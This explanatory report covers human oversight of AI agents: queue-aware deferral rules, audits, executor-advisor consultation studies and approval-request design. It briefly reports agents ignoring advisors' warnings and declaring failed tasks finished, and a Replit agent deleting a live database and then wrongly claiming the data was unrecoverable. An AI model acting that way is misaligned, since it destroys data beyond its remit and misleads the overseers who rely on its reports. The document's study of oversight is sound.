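Asking less often can catch more mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guard programs, one of which asks its reviewer five times and the other hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action without reading it. (The paper's results come from a model of fatigue and not from a study of people.)

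Suppose, using figures from Anthropic's experiment, that a reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous requests when she gets few requests and 5% when she gets many. Sending her only the riskiest requests will then stop more dangerous actions than sending her everything if the selection includes more than 5/17, or roughly 29%, of the dangerous ones. But even 17% is far too low to protect a company's tax records, so besides sending fewer requests, the company has to improve them or choose better reviewers.

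*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, assigning reviews to people with the right expertise, and keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing the clean-up shouldn't approve the deletions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that each prompt show whether the user could recover from the action, so she knows which prompts deserve more time.

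A standing approval, which lets an agent repeat an action without asking again, also saves attention. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command or resource, excluding high-risk actions, and making approvals easy to revoke. A system shouldn't create them automatically after the user has clicked "allow" many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that she may have done so out of habit or fatigue.

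The company also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. AWS suggests passing the request to another reviewer after a set time and, if that fails, normally blocking the action. Keeping a table for another night is a safe default. But blocking an urgent repair could do more damage than allowing it, so the company should choose the default for each kind of action in advance.

### When requests have to queue

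Reviewers can also fall behind. Each case the agent refers makes later cases wait longer, so the total delay a query causes depends on how many others are already waiting.

Suppose the accountant can handle 10 cases an hour. In a simple queue, where cases arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the average time from arrival to answer is

1/(μ − λ) hours,

where μ is the number of cases she can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 5 arrivals an hour, this is 12 minutes. At 9 an hour, it is a full hour, although each case still takes her only six minutes on average.

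One more referral also delays other cases. The average number of cases in the system is λ/(μ − λ), and this grows with λ at a rate of μ/(μ − λ)². That rate is the total delay, in hours, that an extra referral causes, including its own wait. The table combines it with the earlier rule for whether a query is worth its cost, for a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, a $10 fee, a $500 error and $4 for each hour that any case waits:

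| Arrivals per hour | Average time to an answer | Total delay from one more referral | Ask below this confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 94.7% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 93% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 87% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours | 63% |

When 9 cases arrive an hour, an extra case waits one hour and adds nine hours in total to the waits of others. An agent that counted only its own wait would estimate the cost of asking at $14, but asking costs the company $50.

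#### A threshold that moves with the queue

These are long-run averages, and an agent can do better by looking at how many cases are waiting now. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for this. In their model, at most one case arrives in each round, together with a language model's answer and a confidence level. The system either uses the answer or refers the case to human experts, who are always right. The cost of each round is the sum of

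- a holding cost for every case in the queue,
- a review fee if the system refers the new case, and
- an error cost if it uses a wrong answer.

The best rule is to refer a case when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

τ = 1 − *M*/(error cost).

Here *M* is the full cost of one more referral, including the review fee and the expected increase in all later costs. This is Chow's rule with *M* in place of a fixed cost. As the queue grows, *M* rises and the threshold falls.

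In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight. With these figures, the threshold in the final round is 69% when the queue is empty, 35% when four cases are waiting, and 9% when seven are waiting. An answer with a 50% chance of being right should therefore go to the experts when the queue is empty, but not when four or seven cases are waiting.

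#### Learning how far to trust the model

The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first. Feedback on whether an answer was right is selective and delayed, because the system receives it only for cases it refers to the experts, and only after they have reached those cases.

Suppose the system estimates its accuracy at each confidence level by averaging the results so far. If the first two answers at some level happen to be right, it estimates an accuracy of 100% and stops referring cases at that level to human reviewers. Even if the true accuracy is 60%, the estimate will never be corrected, because no one is checking those answers any more.

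The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, called KL-PBD, avoids this by being pessimistic. For each confidence level, it works out the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, then follows the best rule as if that figure were the truth. With *N* completed reviews, of which a share *h* were right, the figure is the lowest *q* for which

*N* × kl(*h*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*.

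Here *T* is the number of rounds, and kl(*h*, *q*) = *h* log(*h*/*q*) + (1 − *h*) log((1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*)) measures how badly an accuracy of *q* fits the results. If *T* is 100,000 and 90% of the reviewed answers were right, the algorithm assumes an accuracy of 34% after 20 reviews, 75% after 200, and 86% after 2,000. It therefore refers many cases at first and fewer as reviews accumulate. While it learns, it also refers fewer cases when the experts have a long queue.

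Regret is the extra loss compared with a system that knows the model's true accuracy at each level from the start. Saketos and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of *T* if every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, and roughly like √(*KT*) in the worst case, where *K* is the number of confidence levels. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

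They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using two small Qwen models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that took the scores at face value had between 20 and 65 times as much regret as KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the algorithm. On the mathematics problems, where the scores were more informative, taking them at face value worked about as well as the original KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set. Both versions generally did much better than methods that ignored the queue, unless the experts could answer every case at once.

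The simulated experts in these tests never made mistakes or got tired. A real reviewer with a long queue may become less accurate as well as slower, which would be a reason to lower the threshold further. The cases she receives may also take longer than average, since the agent refers the ones it finds hard.

An agent can adjust its threshold for deferring or asking for advice to suit reviewers' workload, but it can't skip a required approval because the owner is busy. If approval requests pile up, the company can add reviewers, make more of the actions reversible, or let the requests wait. It can also review urgent and irreversible actions first.

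### Checking the cases nobody referred

KL-PBD assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once its estimate of accuracy at a level is high enough to stop referring those cases, it gets no more feedback about them, so it wouldn't detect it if the agent began making mistakes on new kinds of table. Any system that sends only uncertain cases for review has the same problem, and would miss the confident mistake about the old orders table.

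The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone. The sample has to be random because any rule that picks suspicious cases will miss the mistakes that don't look suspicious. If the agent makes 10,000 such decisions in a month and a reviewer finds 6 errors in a random 300, the best estimate is an error rate of 2%, or about 200 mistakes.

There may be errors even if reviewers find none in their sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^300. At an error rate of 1%, this is 4.9%, so a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates of about 1% or higher with 95% confidence. There could still be about 100 mistakes among the 10,000 decisions. A clean sample of *n* cases gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, so the company would need a clean sample of about 3,000 to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

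This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only half, she could find no errors in a sample of 300 even with an error rate of about 2%. Checking 300 cases at 10 an hour takes 30 hours, so she may well tire. Audits can at least wait for quiet periods, when they don't delay anyone, as long as the company draws the sample at random beforehand.

A company can also review a larger share of risky actions, such as one deletion in 10 but only one renaming in 100. Each error found in the reviewed deletions then represents about 10 errors, and each one found in the reviewed renamings represents about 100. Without these weights, the overall error estimate would be wrong because deletions are overrepresented in the sample.

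An audit after a deletion measures how often the agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't restore the deleted data. For actions that nobody can undo, the company should select a sample for review before the agent acts and make the agent wait for the result. The reviewer also needs a way to find out the right answer. If she sees only the same 90 days of logs as the agent, she will probably approve deleting the old orders table too. To catch the mistake, she would have to ask the accountant or keep a copy of the table until the end of January.

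## Consulting a stronger model during a long task

Cleaning up a large database can take an agent hundreds of steps. Most of them, such as listing tables and reading logs, need little skill, but a few decisions would benefit from a stronger model. In the executor-advisor arrangement, a cheaper model (the executor) carries out the whole task and gets advice from a stronger model (the advisor) along the way.

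A designer could instead use routing, which chooses one of the two models at the start. But a router can't detect from a request to tidy up a database that the job includes a risky table, so the designer has to either pay for the stronger model at every step or go without it at the one step that needs it. In a cascade, the cheaper model tries the whole task first, and the stronger model redoes it if the attempt looks wrong, so the designer sometimes pays for both.

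In Sowietzki and colleagues' software tests, a router called RouteLLM solved 30.0% of 50 tasks for $25.03. A cascade called AutoMix solved 52.0% for $59.68. Giving every task to the stronger model cost less than AutoMix and solved 62.0%.

An advisor that gives short replies can add little to the cost of a task, but it has to read the record of the task each time, so the same question costs more as the task goes on. At the prices in those tests, a reply of 1,500 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) costs about 2 cents. Reading a record of 20,000 tokens adds 4 cents, and reading one of 100,000 tokens adds 20 cents.

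### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026, Anthropic released an advisor tool for developers, which lets the model doing a task (the executor) consult a stronger model (the advisor). The developer picks both models and can limit the number of queries, but the executor decides when to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, Anthropic's servers then send the advisor everything so far, including the developer's instructions, every tool result and the text the executor has just written. The executor's request itself contains no question. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

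This prevents the executor from leaving out an important fact, such as the 90-day limit of the logs. If the executor has a specific doubt, it can write it down before asking, and the advisor will read that too. But the advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file the executor overlooked. Pydantic offers a similar tool in which the executor can write its own question, and the two models can come from different companies.

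Some of the newest advisor models return their advice to the executor in encrypted form, which the developer can't read. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, returns readable text. A company that may have to explain a deletion could reasonably prefer the older advisor.

#### Anthropic's own results

In Anthropic's April tests, adding Claude Opus 4.6 as an advisor raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 percentage points on 300 programming problems in nine languages and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. Extra queries can reduce the total cost if good advice keeps the model doing the task from spending a long time on the wrong approach. With an advisor, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. This was 29% lower than Sonnet's score without an advisor, but Haiku cost 85% less per task.

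In the programming comparison, Anthropic let Sonnet reason before answering only when it worked alone, and gave it special coding instructions only when it had an advisor. Some of the saving may therefore have come from turning off the reasoning. The Haiku result is easier to interpret because reasoning was off in both cases and Haiku got no special instructions. Anthropic has since released newer versions of all three models, and says that the benefit shrinks as the executor gets closer to the advisor in ability.

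#### When the executor should ask

Anthropic found that executors tend to ask too rarely, particularly on coding tasks. It recommends two or three queries per coding task. The executor should ask after looking at the relevant files but before committing to an approach, and also when it is stuck. On difficult tasks, it should ask again after writing and testing its work.

A badly timed reminder to consult the advisor can lower a model's results. When Haiku 4.5 hadn't asked by the end of its first turn, a short reminder raised the share of tasks it passed by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the advisor had too little to read by then.

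The best rule also depends on the kind of work. When Anthropic told Haiku to ask before making its first change to any file, its pass rate on coding tasks rose by about 7.5 points. Nearly the same instructions lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points.

Claude Code has an experimental version of the tool. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, users can ask for more or fewer consultations in their instructions, but no setting can force or limit consultations. Users can also have a stronger model write a plan for a cheaper one to carry out. In the database clean-up, however, the planner would have finished before the agent found the old orders table.

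### ARIA: learning when to ask

An executor that decides when to ask for advice must recognise its own mistakes, which language models often fail to do. In October 2026, Sowietzki and colleagues at ETH Zurich proposed ARIA, a small separate program that decides instead. It learns from experience when advice is worth its price, and it leaves the executor and the stronger model unchanged.

ARIA can call the advisor at three kinds of moment, known as contact points:

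- before the executor's next instruction
- when progress has stalled and the agent is about to make a new plan
- just before the agent delivers its final result.

The advisor reads the full record and recommends what to do next. If it finds a problem just before delivery, the agent gets one more round of revision.

At each contact point, ARIA describes the situation with three observable facts:

| Fact | Possible values |
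|---|---|
| Progress | First contact point; second or third; any later one; just before delivery |
| Latest output | None yet; no error; an error |
| Earlier advice in this task | No; yes |

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. ARIA does not use the executor's stated confidence. It also cannot determine whether the work is correct, because the wrong approach may still produce output without an error message. For example, a command that deletes the old orders table would run without an error.

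#### Working out a return

ARIA learns from a score called the return. For a whole task, this is

*G* = *Y* − κ*N*,

where *Y* is 1 if the executor solved the task and 0 if it didn't, *N* is the number of consultations, and κ is the price of each one. The designer sets this price through a number λ. In the main tests λ is 0.10, which means that asking at every contact point costs a tenth of a solved task. In the software tests, an average consultation cost $0.0490 and asking at every contact point cost $0.1663 per task, so

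κ = 0.10 × 0.0490/0.1663 ≈ 0.0295.

Suppose the agent reaches five contact points while fixing a bug. ARIA calls the advisor at the second and fifth, and the fix works. The return for the whole task is 1 − 2 × 0.0295 = 0.941. To judge each decision, ARIA counts only the consultations from that point on, so the first two decisions each get a return of 0.941 and the last three about 0.971. If the fix had failed, the return for the whole task would have been −0.059.

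ARIA averages these scores for each choice in each state. Suppose the executor has been about to deliver error-free work, with no earlier advice, 40 times. ARIA did not ask for advice in 20 of these cases, and the executor solved 6, for an average of 0.30. ARIA asked in the other 20, and the executor solved 11 without further advice, for an average of 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52. ARIA should therefore ask in this state. Learning from the results of complete attempts in this way is called Monte Carlo control.

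ARIA has to try both choices to compare them, so it chooses at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later in training. After about 150 practice attempts on the software tasks, the researchers stopped updating its table of averages and tested it on new tasks. ARIA stays silent in any state that never came up during practice.

This is the basic cost rule with the value of a solved task set to 1. A consultation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points. Setting λ = 0.10 values a solved software task at $0.1663/0.10, or about $1.66, so a company that values a working fix at $50 should set λ about 30 times lower.

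### The results

The executor was Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Methods that used the advisor could consult it at most four times per task. SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, asks agents to fix problems in real programs. The costs below are for one run of all 50 test tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost | Consultations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
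| Executor alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | 0 |
| Ask at random contact points | 28.0% | $17.33 | 2.53 |
| The agent decides when to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 | 0.41 |
| Ask at every contact point | 34.0% | $21.39 | up to 4 |
| Fixed rules based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3% | $21.50 | 2.75 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | 2.78 |
| Advisor alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | – |

ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models for less than half the cost of the stronger one. A company could also solve 48% of tasks by randomly assigning 68% of them to the stronger model, but that would cost $34.95.

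The other two benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 50 varied jobs on a command line, and the telecom part of τ²-bench, with 40 customer-service tasks:

| Method | Terminal-Bench: solved | Terminal-Bench: cost | τ²-bench: solved | τ²-bench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 21.3% | $9.76 | 72.5% | $5.07 |
| Random contact points | 30.7% | $22.25 | 85.8% | $8.24 |
| The agent decides | 30.0% | $18.47 | 87.5% | $6.16 |
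| Every contact point | 35.3% | $27.94 | 87.5% | $9.01 |
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | $27.47 | 83.3% | $7.13 |
| ARIA | 34.7% | $24.93 | 93.3% | $7.77 |
| Advisor alone | 51.3% | $60.99 | 98.3% | $22.50 |

ARIA, the fixed rules and asking at every contact point solved practically the same number of tasks on Terminal-Bench, and ARIA was only slightly cheaper. Terminal-Bench tasks have less in common, so experience on one is probably less useful for the next. Of the 150 attempts, though, ARIA and the fixed rules each solved 12 that the other failed.

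#### Timing mattered more than volume

On SWE-bench, ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than a system that consulted at random times, with only about 10% more consultations. This is the best evidence that the timing of consultations matters. ARIA's advantage over the fixed rules was 6.7 points, or about three tasks in 50, which could be partly luck.

More than half of ARIA's consultations on SWE-bench came just before delivery. The random choices during training make it possible to test directly whether asking then helped. When the agent was about to deliver error-free work and had received no earlier advice, consulting raised its chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 15 to 85 points, but the estimates for asking just before delivery were also clearly positive on Terminal-Bench.

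Asking at every contact point probably did so badly because, with a limit of four consultations, the agent could use them all before it had a result for the advisor to check. When the researchers raised the limit to ten, this method solved 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks for about $27.81. It solved more tasks than ARIA and cost about $1.70 for each extra task solved, so a company that can afford roughly twice as many consultations may not need ARIA's timing.

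The best time to ask was different in customer service, where 82% of ARIA's consultations came mid-task. The executor's mistakes there rarely produced error messages. A single consultation at the start helped little on any benchmark. On SWE-bench, it raised the success rate from 18.0% to 24.0%, and on τ²-bench the rate fell slightly.

Left to decide for itself when to ask, the agent asked only about once every two tasks. Between 64% and 77% of these requests came in the last third of the task, depending on the benchmark. ARIA made only 7% of its requests that late on τ²-bench and 25% on Terminal-Bench, but 47% on SWE-bench, so the agent's main problem on SWE-bench was probably that it asked too rarely. This fits Anthropic's experience with coding tasks and the earlier tests in which agents often failed to ask people for missing facts.

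#### Advice that the executor ignored

Sowietzki and colleagues also examined why attempts failed. When the executor worked alone on SWE-bench, the main problem in 86% of failures was poor checking of the result. With ARIA, this fell to 34%, but in 58% of the remaining failures the main problem was that the executor ignored advice it had received.

That is about 45 of the 150 attempts. If following the advice had led to success in all of them, ARIA would have solved 78% of the tasks, more than the 62% that the stronger model solved alone. So some of the ignored advice was probably not good enough to solve the task.

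The 58% figure is also uncertain because the language model that gave the advice also classified the failures. The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and agreed with the model's classification in 35, but in only 7 of the 10 that involved ARIA. They did confirm the basic problem. In every case they checked where the advisor had said in its last reply that the work was off track, the executor received the warning, made no correction and declared the task finished.

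With the agent deciding when to ask for advice, ignoring advice was never the main cause of a failure. An agent may be more willing to use advice it requested, but this one asked so rarely that it had little advice to ignore.

### When the stronger model should do all the work

ARIA looks less attractive if a solved task is worth more than a few dollars. Giving every SWE-bench task to the stronger model costs $23.81 more than ARIA and solves seven more tasks, or $3.40 for each extra one. Each extra solved task costs about $4.30 on Terminal-Bench and $7.40 on τ²-bench. If an unsolved task takes an hour of a programmer's time, the stronger model is clearly the better buy. The executor-advisor arrangement makes more sense for large numbers of low-value tasks, or when the stronger model is too slow or in short supply.

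Developers can also make a stronger model cheaper to run by lowering its effort setting, but the researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro only at high effort. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, notes that a stronger model at low effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, partly because of lower prices. The researchers still have to show that ARIA can beat the simpler option of running a stronger model at low effort.

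Training ARIA on 150 practice attempts would also cost roughly $66, if a practice attempt costs about as much as a test attempt. ARIA saves about 26 cents per task compared with giving a random share of tasks to the stronger model, so recovering the training cost would take about 260 tasks. The practice tasks also have to resemble the later work.

The evidence so far covers one pair of models from the same family, working in one agent framework. Another pair might share fewer errors or respond differently to advice. Each benchmark has 40 or 50 test tasks, so one task changes a run's success rate by 2.5 or 2 percentage points. The researchers also chose SWE-bench practice tasks that at least one of the models could solve. They didn't filter the test tasks this way, so ARIA may have learned to expect too much from advice.

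OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions and signs that models had been trained on some of the problems. Every method was tested on the same 50 tasks, so the comparisons are more reliable than the success rates. But if the advisor has memorized a published solution, its advice could look more useful than it would be on new work.

### Training the executor to use advice

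ARIA can improve the timing of advice, but it can't make the executor follow it. As Sowietzki and colleagues describe it, *SWE-Protégé* (2026) addresses both problems by training a small software agent to recognise when it needs expert help and to act on the guidance. This seems to address ignored advice more directly than ARIA does.

The training approach requires a model that the designer can retrain, which rules out many of the models that companies rent. ARIA needs only a table of 24 states and works with any pair of models, provided the agent has similar contact points. Sowietzki and colleagues compared ARIA only with methods that leave the models unchanged, so their tests don't show which approach works better. A designer who can retrain the executor could also combine the two approaches by training it to use advice and using ARIA to time the consultations.

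An executor that follows advice more readily will also follow bad advice more readily. Training should therefore include cases where the advisor is wrong. Otherwise, the executor may learn to follow advice even when a file or a test contradicts it.

### Predicting the value of advice before paying

ARIA's table treats every case in the same state alike. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate what each reply would be worth before paying for it. Their method predicts the possible replies and works out what the agent would do after each one. It asks only if

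predicted gain − safety margin ≥ price.

The safety margin allows for errors in the prediction. Suppose an agent in a simple game is about to turn left. It predicts a 60% chance that the advisor's reply will be "turn left", a 30% chance that it will be "go forward", and a 10% chance that it will be unreadable. Only "go forward" would change what the agent does, and it would raise the expected score by 0.2. The predicted gain is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With a safety margin of 0.02, the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is 0.04 or less.

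After the agent receives advice, it checks it in a separate step. It takes the suggested action only if a cautious estimate of the action's value is close enough to the best that any action might achieve, and the action looks at least as good as the agent's own choice.

Shihab and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent learns to follow simple instructions. The advisors were two small Qwen models. The results over 60 rounds with the smaller advisor, averaged over 20 runs, were:

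| Method | Score on "go to the object" | Calls | Score on the second task | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Ask when the predicted gain exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking the advisor constantly was worse than never asking, because its poor suggestions kept overriding an agent that was learning to do better. The new method avoided this with about 98% fewer calls and improved the score on the first task. On the second task, it called the advisor 59 times but made no clear difference. The larger advisor gave similar results.

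The gain may not have come from choosing the right moments to ask for advice. Shihab and colleagues also tested a simple schedule that made the same number of calls early in each round. Their method did not clearly beat this schedule on either task with either advisor, and it beat random timing in only one of the four comparisons. The benefit on the first task also faded with practice, and after 500 rounds it was no longer clear that advice had helped.

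The version with a mathematical guarantee never consulted the stronger model in these tests, because its safety margin of 2.14 was larger than any possible gain. The version that worked used a smaller margin estimated from trial data, and the guarantee doesn't cover that margin.

These results don't contradict ARIA's, since ARIA had a much more capable advisor and tasks where a final check could catch serious mistakes. But a simple schedule was hard to beat in both studies. It tied with ARIA on Terminal-Bench and came within three or four tasks of it on SWE-bench. A designer can start by having the executor consult the advisor once before committing to an approach and once before delivering the result, then test whether a learned method does better on the company's own tasks.

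## Putting the question and weighing the answer

An advisor model can read the full record of a long task before it replies. A person usually has time for a few lines, so the agent, or the program around it, has to select what she needs to know. A typical approval prompt for the old orders table gives her very little:

> Allow the agent to run DROP TABLE orders_old? Yes / No

The owner can't tell from this what the table contains, why the agent thinks nobody uses it, or whether she could get it back. Some commands reveal even less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A better request would be:

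| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Permanently delete the table orders_old (41,200 orders from 2014 to 2019) from the live database. Nothing else changes. |
| Evidence | No program in the company's code mentions the table. The server logs show no use of it in the past 90 days. |
| Doubt | The logs don't go back far enough to reveal a yearly job. Does anyone use this table by hand, for example for tax? |
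| Cost of a mistake | The company could not rebuild these records. |
| Alternatives | Rename the table until the end of February, which takes a few minutes to undo, or keep it for about $20 in storage. |
| If nobody replies by 5 pm on Friday | The table stays as it is, and the clean-up continues without it. |

The doubt is probably the most useful part, because it shows the owner which fact would change the decision. If she doesn't know the answer, she can forward the question to the accountant. The reply buttons should be "delete", "rename" and "keep", since "yes" alone wouldn't answer the question about tax.

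Published advice on such requests overlaps with this list but doesn't cover all of it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends describing the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps so far, but doesn't mention alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting the reviewer edit the action as well as approve or reject it. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, adds that the reviewer needs a visible way to ask a question or pass the decision to someone else.

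### Testing four versions of a request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests how much the content of a permission request matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks a reviewer for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows where the file's contents came from.

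The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 actions, half of them harmful:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
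| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a few words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, stating it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful actions. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each of the last two versions.

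In the researchers' proposed system, a separate monitor writes the statement of effects from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's account may be wrong. For example, after the Replit agent deleted a live database, it claimed that nobody could restore the data, but the restore worked, according to *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin.

### Whether to reveal the agent's own answer

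An approval request has to state what the agent wants to do, but an agent that asks for advice or defers a decision can leave out its own answer. Including the answer saves time, since checking a proposal is usually quicker than starting from nothing, but it may pull the reviewer towards the same answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Doctors who give second opinions face the same problem. In a randomised trial by Elmore and colleagues (2022), *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, specialists examined skin biopsies without any earlier diagnosis, then examined the same biopsies more than a year later with another doctor's diagnosis. Healio (2022) reports that the trial covered 149 specialists and 5,322 interpretations. The specialists moved towards the earlier diagnosis, which led some of them from a right answer to a wrong one.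 According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the results were similar even for specialists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. The researchers recommend hiding the first opinion from anyone asked for an independent one.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found a smaller effect in routine work. They studied 1,119,191 women in England whose mammograms two readers had checked. At a woman's first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall her for more tests, the second agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Disagreements went to further readers, so a second reader who went along with the first could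 prevent a useful check.

Among women recalled for tests, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, compared with 20.6% when they could. But the screening centres weren't randomly assigned to a method, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader couldn't see their decisions. Part of the difference may therefore come from the centres.

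Anchoring makes a reviewer less likely to catch an agent's mistakes and makes her agreement weaker evidence that the agent is right. Suppose the agent is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer who judges independently is right 90% of the time. She will object to 18 of the agent's 20 mistakes, and the answers they agree on will be right 97% of the time. If she instead copies the agent's answer in a third of cases, she will object to only 12 of the mistakes, and the answers they agree on will be right 90% of the time. If the agent didn't allow for this, her agreement would make it too confident.

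The agent can avoid the problem by asking for the reviewer's answer first, then revealing its own and asking about any difference. This takes two replies, so if there is time for only one, the agent should put the evidence before its own answer. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after seeing background information and a number that could serve as an anchor. On average, their estimates moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor first, and 68% when they saw it last. With an anchor of 100 and a true value of 200, those would be estimates of 151 and 168. Showing the anchor last reduced anchoring but did not remove it, and the result comes from a single preprint.

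Hurried reviewers benefit most from seeing a proposed answer, but they may also be the most easily anchored to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that an AI system's estimates influenced pathologists more under time pressure.

If the reviewer is another model, hiding the agent's answer takes almost no effort. Anthropic's advisor tool sends the advisor everything the executor has written, including any conclusions, so a designer who wants an independent opinion has to send a separate request that leaves those conclusions out.

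### One action, for a limited time

Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an agent's order for replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. If the system treats her approval as permission to buy machinery, the agent can place an order she never saw.

To prevent this, an approval should cover only the action on the screen. UT Austin's slides describe one way to enforce the limit:

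1. The agent prepares an exact request, including the target, the values, the time and the conditions that must hold.
2. The system computes a digest of the request, a short code that changes if anybody alters any part of it.
3. The reviewer approves that digest. Her approval works once and expires after a set time, 15 minutes in the example.
4. Just before acting, the system checks that the digest still matches, the approval hasn't expired and the conditions still hold. If any check fails, the agent has to prepare a new request.
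5. Afterwards, the system records what actually happened.

For the old orders table, one condition could be that nobody has read or changed the table since the owner approved the deletion. If the accountant opens it ten minutes after the approval, the system blocks the deletion and the agent has to ask again.

An approval still needs an expiry date even if the agent checks the conditions, because the agent can check only facts it has access to. The owner might approve a deletion on Monday and hear on Wednesday that the tax office wants to see old orders. Suppose news of this kind arrives at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that it has arrived is about 0.03% after 15 minutes, 3% after a day and 21% after a week. A shorter limit is safer, but the agent will have to ask again more often if it can't act at once. If the agent plans to delete the table on Saturday night, it would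 do better to ask on Saturday than to get an approval on Monday that lasts all week.

### When nobody replies

An agent that gets no reply can wait, take a reversible step, or drop the action. UT Austin's slides rule out treating an absent reviewer as permission, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends that the agent pause. The best default depends on what the delay costs:

| Default | Suitable when | Example | Main risk |
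|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | delay costs little | Deleting an unused table | Other work gets stuck behind the request |
| Take a reversible step | delay is expensive and a temporary fix exists | Restoring yesterday's version of a broken payment system | The step turns out to be harder to undo than expected |
| Drop the action | the action will soon be pointless or out of date | Sending a reminder about a meeting that starts in an hour | Nobody notices that it didn't happen |

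*Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, by the software company Temporal, describes an agent that can wait hours, days or indefinitely for a reply without using any computing power. The agent cancels the action if no reply comes within a time limit. This prevents the owner from approving an old request weeks later, when she no longer remembers what it was about.

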